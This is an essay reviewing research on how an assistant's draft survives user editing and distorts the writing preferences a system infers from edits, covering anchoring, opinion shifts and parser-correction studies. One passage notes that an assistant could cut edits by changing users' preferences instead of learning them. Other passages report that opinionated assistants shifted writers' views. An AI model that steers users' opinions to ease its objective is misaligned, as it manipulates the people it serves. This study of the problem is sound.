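# When users edit an assistant's draft: how the draft shapes the final text and distorts the preferences inferred from it

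## What an edited draft can and cannot say about a writer's preferences

Writing assistants based on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate more of it) often draft an email, a summary or a medical note, which a person then edits and uses. Since the software can keep both versions, several research groups have tried to learn from the edits how the person likes to write, so that later drafts need less editing. But part of the edited text is there only because the assistant wrote it, so a system that learns from this text is partly learning from the assistant's own output.

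*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) gives an example in which an assistant summarises an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. The assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer style, so it organises the summary under four questions: what a hot dog is, how people prepare it, where it came from and where it is most popular. The user wants a text for young children and edits the summary accordingly, calling the hot dog a "yummy snack" and the toppings "fun stuff", and adding exclamation marks. The user keeps the four questions in the same order, in slightly simpler words. When the same user summarises the article without seeing the assistant's version, they write two short paragraphs for children with no questions.

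Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues draw attention to the questions that survived from the assistant's draft, but other features survived too. The edited summary lists the assistant's nine toppings in the same order, down to the sauerkraut and the jalapeños, while the independent summary names four. The edited summary is about 175 words long and the independent one about 90. A system that inferred this user's preferred length or level of detail from the edited summary would therefore get both wrong.

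The edits in this example came from a *simulated user*, a language model told to act as a user with stated preferences. Here it was told to prefer a style for young children. The wrong inference was also assumed, not made by the assistant. The example shows how the problem could arise, but not how often or how strongly it arises in people. It has only one independent summary for comparison, and another attempt might have used questions by chance. A model with a single stated preference may also leave alone whatever that preference doesn't mention, whereas a person with opinions about layout would have started deleting.

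### The terms and the loop

The *draft*, y, is the text the assistant produces before the user edits it. The *final text*, y′, is the text after the user's edits. The *unaided text* is what the same user would write for the same task without seeing a draft, which here is the two short paragraphs.

A user's *latent preference* is what they want from the text, which the system cannot observe directly. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons it stays hidden. Users may leave it out of their request, they may not be fully aware of it, and it may change with the occasion, as when someone writes informally to family and formally to a colleague. The *inferred preference* is the system's estimate of the latent one. It can be a written description ("question answering style") or changes to a model's weights, the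 numbers that training adjusts.

A *retained feature* is a property of the draft that is still in the final text, whether or not the user wanted it. The four questions and the list of nine toppings are both retained features. *Contamination* is the part of an inferred preference that comes from the draft and not from the user. The hot dog example ends with the edited summary, so it does not include a new contaminated inference. Contamination would follow if the system now found question headings in y′ and recorded that the user likes them, or if it kept its existing entry because the user had not objected.

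Gao and colleagues set out the whole process as a protocol, which is the basis of PRELUDE, their framework for learning written descriptions of preferences. The user brings a task and its context, such as an article to summarise. The system infers a preference from earlier rounds and uses it to generate a draft, which the user edits into the final text. The protocol then scores the system by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. The system uses the two texts to revise its inferred preference before the next task. The aim is to keep the total edit distance over all rounds as low as possible.

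Suppose a system wrongly infers that a user likes questions and puts some in a draft. The user changes the tone but leaves the questions in. The system then treats the final text as evidence of what the user prefers, so it includes questions in the next draft too. This can happen even if the user never liked them.

If the user makes no edits, the protocol sets y′ = y and the cost is zero. This convention is natural, but it treats every unedited draft as approved. The cost is zero whether the user is delighted with the draft or too rushed to edit it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues make a related criticism of PRELUDE's simulated user, which first decides whether a draft is satisfactory and edits only if it is not. A draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences and one that meets all of them can both pass this check and leave identical records.

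### Why developers want edits

Developers usually teach a language model what people prefer by paying annotators to compare pairs of its responses. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, argue for edits as an alternative. Edits accumulate as people use the product, at no extra cost to the developer. They also come from people who need the text, which gives some assurance of quality that hired annotators, who have no use for either response, do not provide. Gao and colleagues add that most users have no practice writing instructions for a model and will find it easier to correct a nearly right draft than to experiment with new requests.

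These are good reasons, and some professions already produce many edited drafts. Clinicians review and correct machine-written notes before the notes enter a patient's record, and vendors routinely collect the corrections.

Someone who needs an email has a reason to fix what is wrong with the draft, but also a reason to stop editing once it is good enough. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that users may only partly improve a draft, and that the best response may still be far from the edited version, y′. They think one can still safely infer that the user preferred y′ to the original draft, y.

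That comparison is useful, but it provides evidence only about what changed. The edited hot dog summary is better than the draft because its tone suits children. Both versions have the four questions, so the user's preference between them is no evidence about whether the user wants questions. A system that treats the edited text y′ as a complete sample of what the user wants makes a much stronger assumption than one that treats y′ only as an improvement on the draft y. The two assumptions differ on retained features such as the questions, which only the first treats as preferred.

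Edits do not always express a preference about writing. Gao and colleagues assume in their framework that a latent preference drives all the edits in a round, but edits to clinical notes do not seem to fit this assumption. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a deployed scribe, a product that drafts the clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit without support in the material the model had received. The clinician may have known of a recent laboratory result or an unrecorded conversation. Such an edit may be a valid correction, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the clinician prefers notes with more laboratory results.

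### Unwanted text and changed wants

A draft can lead to the same final text in two ways. It can leave in features that the writer does not want, without changing the writer's preferences, or it can change those preferences. For example, a parent writing about hot dogs who had never thought of using questions might see them in the draft, decide that children enjoy them, and gladly keep them.

Whether the inference is a mistake depends on whether the parent's preferences have changed. If they have not, the unaided text is the right standard, and a system that infers a liking for questions is wrong. If the parent has come to like questions, the same inference is correct, and the unaided text reflects a preference the parent no longer holds. Only the first case is contamination in the strict sense. One may still object to an assistant influencing its users to adopt its habits, but better inference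 would not address that objection.

The cases are hard to tell apart in practice. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which writing with a language model changed the opinions people expressed, as well as their word choice. A changed opinion in the text could be a view the writer now holds or one the writer only left in. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the writer again later, away from the text.

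### Liked, tolerated or missed

Suppose that the wants have stayed put. A retained feature still has three possible explanations: the user liked it, tolerated it or missed it.

A writer who notices a feature of the draft will remove it only if the benefit of removing it outweighs the effort. If the feature is still there in the final text, the writer may like it, not care about it, or dislike it too little to bother removing it. The writer may also not have noticed it, in which case they could have any opinion of it, including strong dislike.

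A user may leave a feature of the draft unchanged because they like it, tolerate it, or didn't notice it. The final text is the same in all three cases, but the next draft should differ. The system should keep a feature the user likes and usually omit one they only tolerate, since omitting it takes the user no effort. If the user didn't notice the feature, the lack of an edit doesn't show whether they want it.

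The best evidence on how real writers divide among these explanations comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on political propositions. For each proposition, a model then generated a paragraph from the writer's own rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer was told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes in only 23% of cases. When they had to choose between the two paragraphs, they strictly preferred the model's in 63% of cases, and in 52.1% of those they said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

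Writers seem to mostly like what they leave in. They had already written their own paragraph, so laziness does not explain the choice. But separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs had involved AI, rated the writers' political opinions as more extreme in the AI versions, even after the writers' edits. When asked how acceptable they would find it if AI made their political stance seem more extreme, writers gave an average of 35 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 81 for AI making their writing clearer. An unedited paragraph can therefore be clear in a way its writer welcomes and strident in a way its writer would reject, and a record of edits does not distinguish the two. Whether the writer liked, tolerated or overlooked something has to be judged for each feature, not for the text as a whole.

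Röttger and colleagues then tested whether writers fail to notice such distortions or accept them in exchange for better prose. They gave 669 new writers a notice, which the writers had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the notice warned of distortions that writers tend to dislike, ones they tend to welcome, or both; a control group saw no notice. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or on how often they preferred the machine's paragraph. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the possible distortions is unlikely to explain this preference, which would suggest that writers accept the distortions rather than overlook them.

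That conclusion holds for ignorance of the general tendency, but it is less secure for simple oversight. A writer can believe a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, read the whole paragraph, and still not notice which sentence does so.

Baumler and colleagues found the same ambiguity in more personal writing, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Their 81 participants edited machine drafts to match their own style. By an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to machine writing than to the participants' unaided texts, but the participants judged both equally representative of their own style. Baumler and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing among them. Participants may have overlooked the remaining machine style or accepted it as close enough. The measure may also respond to features of language that the writers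 don't consider part of their style and so had no reason to correct. This last possibility is a caution for researchers as well as developers, because users may not care about a retained feature that only an automatic measure can detect.

A text written without the draft would settle some of these questions, but not all of them, because a writer who would never have thought of question headings may still be pleased to find them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues could produce such a text because their user was a model, which can repeat a task with no memory of the draft. A person who has read the draft can't do the same, and a clinician who uses machine-drafted notes to save time is unlikely to write a second set by hand for comparison. Jeong and colleagues therefore assume, in their experiments on learning from edits, that the summaries clinicians would have written on their own are not available.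 Ordinary logs contain y and y′ but not the unaided text, and contamination depends on how y′ differs from that text.

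## Why a writer's final text follows the draft

A writer's final text can differ from what they would have written unaided for at least four reasons. They may start from the draft, edit towards what they want, and stop too soon. They may notice a flaw but leave it because fixing it is too much trouble. They may not notice the flaw at all. Or they may adopt an idea or opinion from the draft as their own. The log can look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a button that removes question headings would help a writer who finds it tedious to delete them by hand, but not one who has come to like them.

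Psychologists might call any of these *anchoring*. Chapman (2002) separates three uses of the word: the procedure of showing people a salient but uninformative number, the resulting influence on their judgements, and the psychological process behind that influence. In the second sense, anchoring means only that a judgement stays close to a value or text the person saw beforehand, whatever the process behind it.

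### Stopping too soon

The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants estimated percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. This 20-point difference was more than a third of the 55-point difference between the random starting points. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

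In another of their demonstrations, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product, with no starting value given. The median answer was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate from the result, which is larger in the descending order. If so, people anchor on their own unfinished work as well as on what others show them.

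Both results fit *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at an initial value and move away from it, but not far enough. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) proposed that this happens because people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to search for a more accurate one. Someone guessing the temperature at which water boils on a high mountain may start from 100°C, know that this is too high, and work downwards. If anything between 70 and 90 seems plausible to them, they stop at 90. Simmons and colleagues (2010) describe the process as a loop in which people test whether the estimate is "good enough", move it if it isn't, and test again. Since many values usually seem plausible, the loop tends to end near its starting point.

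The same could happen with the length of a text. An editor who finds anything from 100 to 200 words acceptable may cut a 300-word draft to 200 and expand a 60-word draft to 100. Both lengths satisfy the editor, but a system that learned from the final texts would record two different preferences.

Whether this theory covers drafts is less clear, because Epley and Gilovich's evidence concerned anchors that people had generated themselves, like the 100°C in the example, whereas a draft comes from the assistant. In an earlier paper, *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, they reported that participants mentioned adjusting only when the anchor was their own. The main rival theory, *selective accessibility*, explains supplied anchors without adjustment. In this theory, considering a value brings to mind information that fits it. A writer who has just read a list of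 nine hot dog toppings would easily think of reasons to mention all nine.

Simmons and colleagues think that the two theories complement each other and that the distinction between supplied and self-generated anchors is not fundamental. They argue in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* that adjustment is hard to detect when people are unsure which way to adjust. Someone who doesn't know whether the truth lies above or below a supplied number may move either way when they try harder, so their estimate may not end up further from the anchor. This would explain why payment failed to help in the wheel experiment. It also suggests that payment would help editors more when they know which way to change a draft, such as when a letter is too stiff, than when they are unhappy with its length but unsure whether to cut or add.

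Anchoring is better established than Epley and Gilovich's account of when people adjust further. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one failed and one mixed replication of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) found evidence against the claim that a warning changes how far people adjust from anchors they generate themselves. Röseler and colleagues (2024) found robust anchoring that did not change with warnings, mental load, or how much people enjoy thinking. Telling users to think harder is therefore unlikely to help much.

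A person may also be right to stop adjusting a guess early. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) modelled estimation as a Markov chain, here a series of random steps from one guess to the next, favouring more probable values. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but the guesses become reasonably accurate well before then. If each step takes time, it may be best to stop while the guess is still biased towards the starting point.

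A simple calculation shows why, using regular steps in place of the model's random ones. Suppose a guess starts 40 units from the right answer, each step halves the remaining distance, and the person loses one point for every unit of error left at the end. If each step carries a penalty of 4 points, three steps are best, leaving an error of 5 and a total loss of 17, compared with 18 for two steps and 18.5 for four. If the penalty is 12 points, the person should take only one step, which leaves an error of 20.

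The theory predicts that people adjust less as their time becomes more valuable. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction and concluded that people come close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. Lieder (2020) goes further and says the work refutes the view that anchoring shows people are fundamentally irrational.

If that is right, a hurried writer will stay closer to the draft than an unhurried writer with the same preferences, and both may be acting sensibly. The assistant can still infer the wrong preferences from their edits, because each writer is weighing their time against the quality of this email and has little reason to consider what the assistant will conclude about the next one.

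People may also avoid adjustments that merely feel large. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports, from seven studies with 5,279 participants, that irrelevant cues affected how far people adjusted their estimates. In one study, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment was 6 than when it was 15. A screen full of crossed-out text might discourage an editor in the same way, though these participants were estimating quantities, not editing text.

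Editing a text differs from estimating a number in two further ways. The wheel's number carried no information, whereas a draft usually contains something useful, so staying near it is partly justified. Also, someone making an estimate has to produce a number, while an editor who changes nothing already has a finished text. This second difference could make a draft a stronger anchor than a number, but the experiments on numbers cannot show how much stronger.

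### Leaving a flaw that is not worth fixing

Now suppose that the writer has finished thinking and knows what they would prefer. For some feature of the draft, let *b* be the benefit to the writer of changing it and *c* the effort of doing so, both in minutes that the writer would give up. A writer who has noticed the feature leaves it in when

*b* < *c*.

A user might be willing to spend two minutes (*b*) getting rid of the question headings in a summary. If reorganising the text under them would take ten minutes (*c*), the headings stay. They also stay if the user loves them, in which case *b* is negative. So when a user notices a feature and leaves it in, we can infer only that *b* is less than *c*. An edit made for reasons of taste is more informative, because it shows that *b* was greater than *c* and the user didn't want the feature.

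An unedited feature is better evidence of a writer's preferences when it would have been easy to change. A writer can delete an exclamation mark in a second, so if they leave one in after a careful reading, it probably doesn't bother them much. But they may keep the structure of an argument even if they dislike it a good deal, because changing it takes much more work.

A writer will throw the draft away if repairing it would take more effort than starting again, or if the flaws they would otherwise leave in bother them more than the extra work of starting over. Records of edited drafts therefore over-represent drafts that were good enough to repair.

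In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with an assistant that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at particular moments. One participant said that coming up with a sentence takes more effort than reading one and deciding whether they agree with it. Others kept a suggestion unless they objected to it. When participants edited text they had accepted, they often shortened it, changed a tense or replaced "however" with "but", and left its framing alone. This would follow from the inequality if changing a framing takes more work than changing a word, but writers who agreed with the framing would also have left it alone.

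In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that people notice a fault and accept it. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write without a language model, and 55 could use one as they liked. In a questionnaire, those who used the model heavily rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the unaided writers rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The questionnaire may have prompted them to notice the fault.

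It is less clear that the heavy users accepted the fault to save effort, since they reported struggling with the writing about as much as the control group did. But the people who struggle most with essays may also have relied most on the model, in which case it may have saved them effort that the comparison doesn't show.

### Missing the flaw

Checking a draft for flaws takes effort too. Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, yet finished only about 7.5% sooner than those without one. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds if the other group had been shown them, and they attribute the difference to reading and judging the suggestions. A writer can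 save that time by reading less. Two interviewees said that after a few good suggestions they trusted the assistant and began to accept sentences before reading to the end.

Small changes can matter. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons, so America may not be ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, told to revise the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, even though the reason now contradicted it. The paragraph still reads smoothly, and a tired author could easily approve it. The students never saw these revisions, so nobody knows how many would have caught such a change.

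*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how often people object when someone alters what they chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair, as annotators are paid to do by AI developers. After four of these choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

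Some of the other 91% of swaps were noticed too. Wu counted a detection only when the participant wrote that this was not the response they had selected. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification matched the response the participant had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. These participants may have written from memory and hardly looked at the page. In another 42 cases the justification matched the substituted response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Nine participants who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore measures how often people let a swap pass, whether or not they noticed it. An edit log has the same limitation because it contains what users changed, not what they noticed.

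These annotators had no stake in the text either, and someone about to send a letter under their own name would probably read it more carefully. The experiment shows that people can approve words they did not choose, and sometimes give reasons for them, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when people edit a draft.

Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 language models. Nine of them accepted the false claim about their choice in at most 1.5% of cases when their earlier answer was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier reasoning was removed. Many experiments on learning from edits use language models as simulated users. If a simulated user can see its stated preferences and the whole draft at every step, it may overlook less than a person would, and such experiments would then understate the effect of this cause.

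### Coming to agree with the draft

The writer may also end up wanting what the draft contains. In an early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, either without help or with an assistant that leaned towards a positive or a critical answer. According to Bhat and colleagues, who build on this work, the assistant's leaning shifted both what participants wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards, often without their awareness. Bhat and colleagues cite this and a related experiment as evidence that opinionated assistants can change people's minds on a range of social issues.

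The reported attitudes matter most because they come from the writer and not from the essay. But attitudes reported soon after writing may fade, so a survey some weeks later would be more convincing.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news, to see whether writers took up the assistant's ideas as well as its sentences. If a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high. The odds that the writer mentioned it in text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-typed words on it.

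The figure of 1.65 is the troubling one for anyone who learns from edits, because the words users add may continue the assistant's ideas. A developer who ignores everything the assistant wrote and learns only from the added words may therefore still pick up the assistant's influence.

Bhat and colleagues rightly describe their results as not strictly causal. The assistant generated suggestions to fit what the writer had already typed, so someone who began by writing about addiction was likely to see more suggestions about it. Some of the association between the suggestions and the essays must therefore come from the writer's influence on the assistant. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence of the assistant's influence, because the writers did not choose which assistant they got. Those with the positive assistant gave more of their essays to global connections and to friends and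 family than the unaided group did, and those with the critical assistant gave more to addiction, bullying and loneliness.

A writer can take up an assistant's topic without agreeing with the opinions it suggests. Two interviewees disliked the suggestions so much that they argued against them, and so still wrote about the subjects the assistant had raised.

In other interviews, the writers did seem to adopt the opinions in the suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the positive side of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said the suggestions had convinced them that the disadvantages were greater. A third would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without help. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*. The writer starts by asking whether they agree with what is on the screen, rather than what they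 think. The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. One cited having rejected some suggestions as evidence that they had not been influenced.

These writers received suggestions mid-sentence, from an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Someone who receives a complete draft is not interrupted this way but may not have begun to think about the subject, so the effect on their views could be weaker or stronger. Bhat and colleagues limit their firmest conclusions to opinionated assistants.

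In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on money and happiness seem to show a change of opinion when people wrote with an ordinary model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers report that extensive use of the model raised the proportion of neutral essays by 68.9%, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would be.

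The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 who had access, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and 12 of those refused to let it write anything. The 68.9% figure comes from comparing only the remaining heavy users with the control group. A person without a firm opinion on money and happiness might well leave more of the essay to a model, and would have written a neutral essay anyway. Random assignment can't rule this out, because it didn't determine who became a heavy user.

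Even if the model caused the neutrality, the study could not show that anyone's mind had changed. Participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI, their writing habits and the finished essay, but were not asked for their own answer to the essay question before or after writing. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays fail to convey their writers' actual opinions. They may be right, since some writers could have kept a balanced conclusion they did not share because rewriting it was too much work. But others could have become less sure of themselves after reading the model's balanced arguments, in which case their essays were accurate.

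### Telling the causes apart

A researcher could intervene in several ways to find out why a particular feature of the draft survived editing. The table lists the expected result of each intervention.

| Intervention | Stopped too soon | Not worth fixing | Not noticed | Changed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the writer for a text closer to what they want | May change | Changes if the payment outweighs the effort | Changes if the writer rereads and sees it | Stays |
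| Point out the feature and leave the fixing to the writer | Usually stays | Stays | Changes if fixing it is worth the effort | Stays |
| Offer to change it with one click | Usually stays | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Ask for an unaided text some weeks later | Usually absent | Usually absent | Usually absent | Present |

Pointing out the feature shows whether the writer had overlooked it, because only a writer who had missed it learns anything new. The notice has to name that specific feature, rather than a general tendency of AI text as in Röttger and colleagues' notices. The one-click offer then shows whether editing effort was the obstacle, because it brings *c* close to zero for a writer who already knows about the flaw. A writer who stopped too soon finds the feature acceptable and has no particular reason to click, but may move further from the draft if a payment makes them keep searching.

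None of these tests is conclusive alone. Paying participants did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, so writers who are paid may still keep a feature of the draft without having changed their view. Giving writers a button to remove a feature can also make them think they should remove it. The researcher could allow for that by offering to remove features the writer is known to want and seeing how often they accept.

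The later unaided text needs to be compared with unaided text from before the draft, since a writer who uses question headings later may have used them all along. The later text should also be on a different subject from the draft, so that the writer isn't simply remembering it. Headings take effort to write as well as to remove, so a writer who wants them may still leave them out.

Neither Bhat and colleagues nor Abdulhai and colleagues pointed out individual features to their writers or later collected unaided texts from them. The evidence shows that each of the four causes is plausible, but not how much each contributes.

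### Whether an adopted idea is the writer's own

The tests may show that the writer has really come to want something because the draft contained it. People disagree about whether a system that learns this preference has learned something true about the writer or has recovered its own output.

Abdulhai and colleagues think an assistant should aim for the text the person would have written unaided, given enough time and effort. By that standard, a writer who would have argued that money brings happiness but hands in a neutral essay has lost something, even if they are satisfied with it. Bhat and colleagues give a reason to agree. Their participants could reject any idea they were shown but could not choose which ideas they were shown, so accepting an idea is weaker evidence of what they think than coming up with it would have been.

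Counting adopted wants as real ones also creates an incentive problem, because an assistant can then reduce the number of edits either by learning what the user likes or by changing it. Over many rounds, changing it could become easier. Abdulhai and colleagues point to research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see, where optimising for engagement can alter what people prefer.

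The opposing argument is that writers often had no finished preference for the draft to distort. Wu draws on work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who hold that people construct many preferences when asked for them rather than retrieving them from memory. If so, the text someone writes unaided also depends on circumstances, including what they happened to remember and how their first sentence came out, much as the students' estimates depended on which numbers they multiplied first. The participant who needed a prompt to think of misinformation may care about it as much as someone who thought of it alone. Writers often take ideas from editors and colleagues, and few people would say that this corrupts their opinions.

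Abdulhai and colleagues' standard even partly allows this argument, because they ask what the person would have written *with enough time and effort*. Given more time, that participant might have read about social media and come across the topic of misinformation without an assistant. In that case, a draft that supplied the idea would have brought the text closer to the standard.

But under the theory of constructed preferences, neither a draft nor a blank page reveals a preference the user already had, so a preference that appears only after the user sees a draft deserves no special weight. Wu uses the theory to criticise current methods and recommends ways of asking that depend less on the setting, such as having people commit to their criteria before they choose.

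The writer's later endorsement of the idea doesn't settle the matter. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face a participant had picked as more attractive, or reversed participants' answers to political questions. The substituted faces influenced later choices, and the reversed answers shifted voting intentions. Without being given any new argument, participants came to hold opinions they had been misled into believing were already theirs.

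A better test is to give similar writers drafts that lean in opposite directions. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, the group with the positive assistant and the group with the critical one moved apart. They should have ended up closer together if the drafts had helped people discover what they already wanted. The assistant's leaning, which was unrelated to the individual writer, partly determined which side of the subject they focused on.

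Even so, the individual ideas may have been the writers' own. A person can sincerely believe both that social media keeps families in touch and that it is addictive, and each assistant would bring out one of those beliefs. A system that learned from the critical group's essays could fairly record that a user is willing to write about addiction, but not that the user wants essays mostly about harm.

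## How much of a machine draft survives editing

A count of unchanged words is a poor measure of a draft's influence, because the writer might have used many of the same words anyway. Someone apologising to a friend will write "I'm sorry" with or without an assistant. The best comparison is with what the writer produces unaided, but few experiments collect this. Other experiments compare editors who started from different drafts, or look in the final text for mistakes from the draft that no careful editor would have wanted to keep.

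### Personal style

Baumler and colleagues did collect unaided writing. Their 81 participants each picked six of eight writing tasks, such as wedding vows and apologies, wrote two of the texts from scratch and edited machine drafts for the other four. They first listed details for the text to mention, inventing them to protect their privacy, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from the list. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but could change as little as they liked.

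To measure style, the researchers used LUAR, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author, even when their subjects differ. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. To check the measure, the researchers took one of a participant's unaided texts and used LUAR to search for the same participant's other unaided text among 81 candidates. LUAR ranked the right one first 45% of the time, against about 1% for guessing.

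On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance rating, the drafts had an average similarity of about 0.51 to the participant's unaided writing and 0.73 to machine writing. After editing, the figures were about 0.56 and 0.69. Editing moved the text towards the writer's style but left it much closer to the machine's. Across all the tasks, measured in units of the typical spread of scores (Hedges' *g*), the text moved 0.55 towards the writer and 0.41 away from the machine. The remaining gap was 1.43.

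On the tasks that mattered most to participants, the difference between the two similarities shrank from 0.22 to 0.13, or by roughly 40%. This figure overstates the *correction share*, α, which is the fraction of the gap between the draft and the user's preference that editing closes. Someone who rewrote the draft completely would presumably end up closer to their own unaided style than to the machine's, so closing the whole gap would take the difference below zero.

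Users' unaided style may not be exactly what they want, either. One participant, who never put a space after a comma, added two lines containing two such commas and a misspelling of "another". This raised the text's similarity to the participant's unaided writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the typing, the similarity dropped to 0.70. Baumler and colleagues do not rule out that the participant omitted the spaces deliberately, but most users would probably prefer an assistant that adds them.

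Counts of particular features are easier to interpret. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" hardly ever appeared in the unaided texts. Each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants deleted each only twice. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes, perhaps because more people recognize the em dash as a sign of machine writing. They also used five times as many contractions as the drafts contained.

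Texts varied widely around these averages. One participant made edits amounting to about a third of the words in an apology, switching to British spelling and admitting to "a bit of a scene in the restaurant". The result was much closer to their unaided style, and an AI detector that had classified the draft as machine-written with near certainty no longer classified the edited version that way. Another participant changed about 9% of their vows, replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband" but leaving most of the promises as they were. Measured by LUAR, the edited vows were slightly further from the participant's own style than the draft had been.

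The participants judged these texts to be as representative of their style as the ones they wrote unaided, so they would not have reported the remaining machine style if asked. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with LUAR's measurements. 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to write this way in future.

Some features of the design could have made the drafts seem more persistent than they are. Nobody was going to receive these letters, and the two unaided texts were on different tasks from the edited ones, so the unaided texts may not have shown habits that a writer keeps for, say, condolences. Other features could have had the opposite effect. The study excluded people who never edited any of their drafts, and those people would have kept everything. It also used tasks in which personal style matters. On tasks that a participant rated below the maximum for importance,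 editing reduced the similarity to machine writing by only about half as much. A routine work email may therefore keep more of the draft's style than a wedding vow.

After editing, different people's texts also resembled one another more than they resembled what each person wrote unaided. A developer who pooled final texts from many users might conclude that the users all like the same phrasing, when that phrasing came from the assistant.

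### The same sentences with different drafts

LUAR can't show whether the surviving features made the text better or worse. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied a task with more definite answers and gave people different starting points for the same sentences.

In one kind of grammatical analysis, an annotator records which other word each word in a sentence depends on, and how. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" as its object. A program that does this is called a *parser*, and developers test parsers against a *gold standard*, a set of analyses they treat as correct. Because analysing sentences by hand is slow, many projects have had people correct a parser's output instead. Berzak and colleagues wanted to know how much of that output ends up in the gold standard.

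The researchers recruited five students who had trained for two months and then worked for five months on a similar annotation project. The students analyzed 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, a second corrected that analysis, a third corrected the Turbo parser's output, and a fourth corrected the RBG parser's. The researchers assigned these roles at random for each sentence, and the correctors did not know whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting.

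This gave three gold standards for the same sentences. Berzak and colleagues then scored the original output of both parsers against each one. The *labelled attachment score* is the percentage of words for which the parser's dependency and label both match the standard.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a human's analysis | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
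| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, score about equally against the human-based standard, but each outscores the other against the standard made by correcting its own output. Turbo scores 4.74 points higher against the standard corrected from its own output than against the one corrected from RBG's. Equally trained people corrected the same sentences in both cases, so the difference comes from the drafts they started from. If Turbo's analyses had simply been right, the people correcting RBG's output should have arrived at them too.

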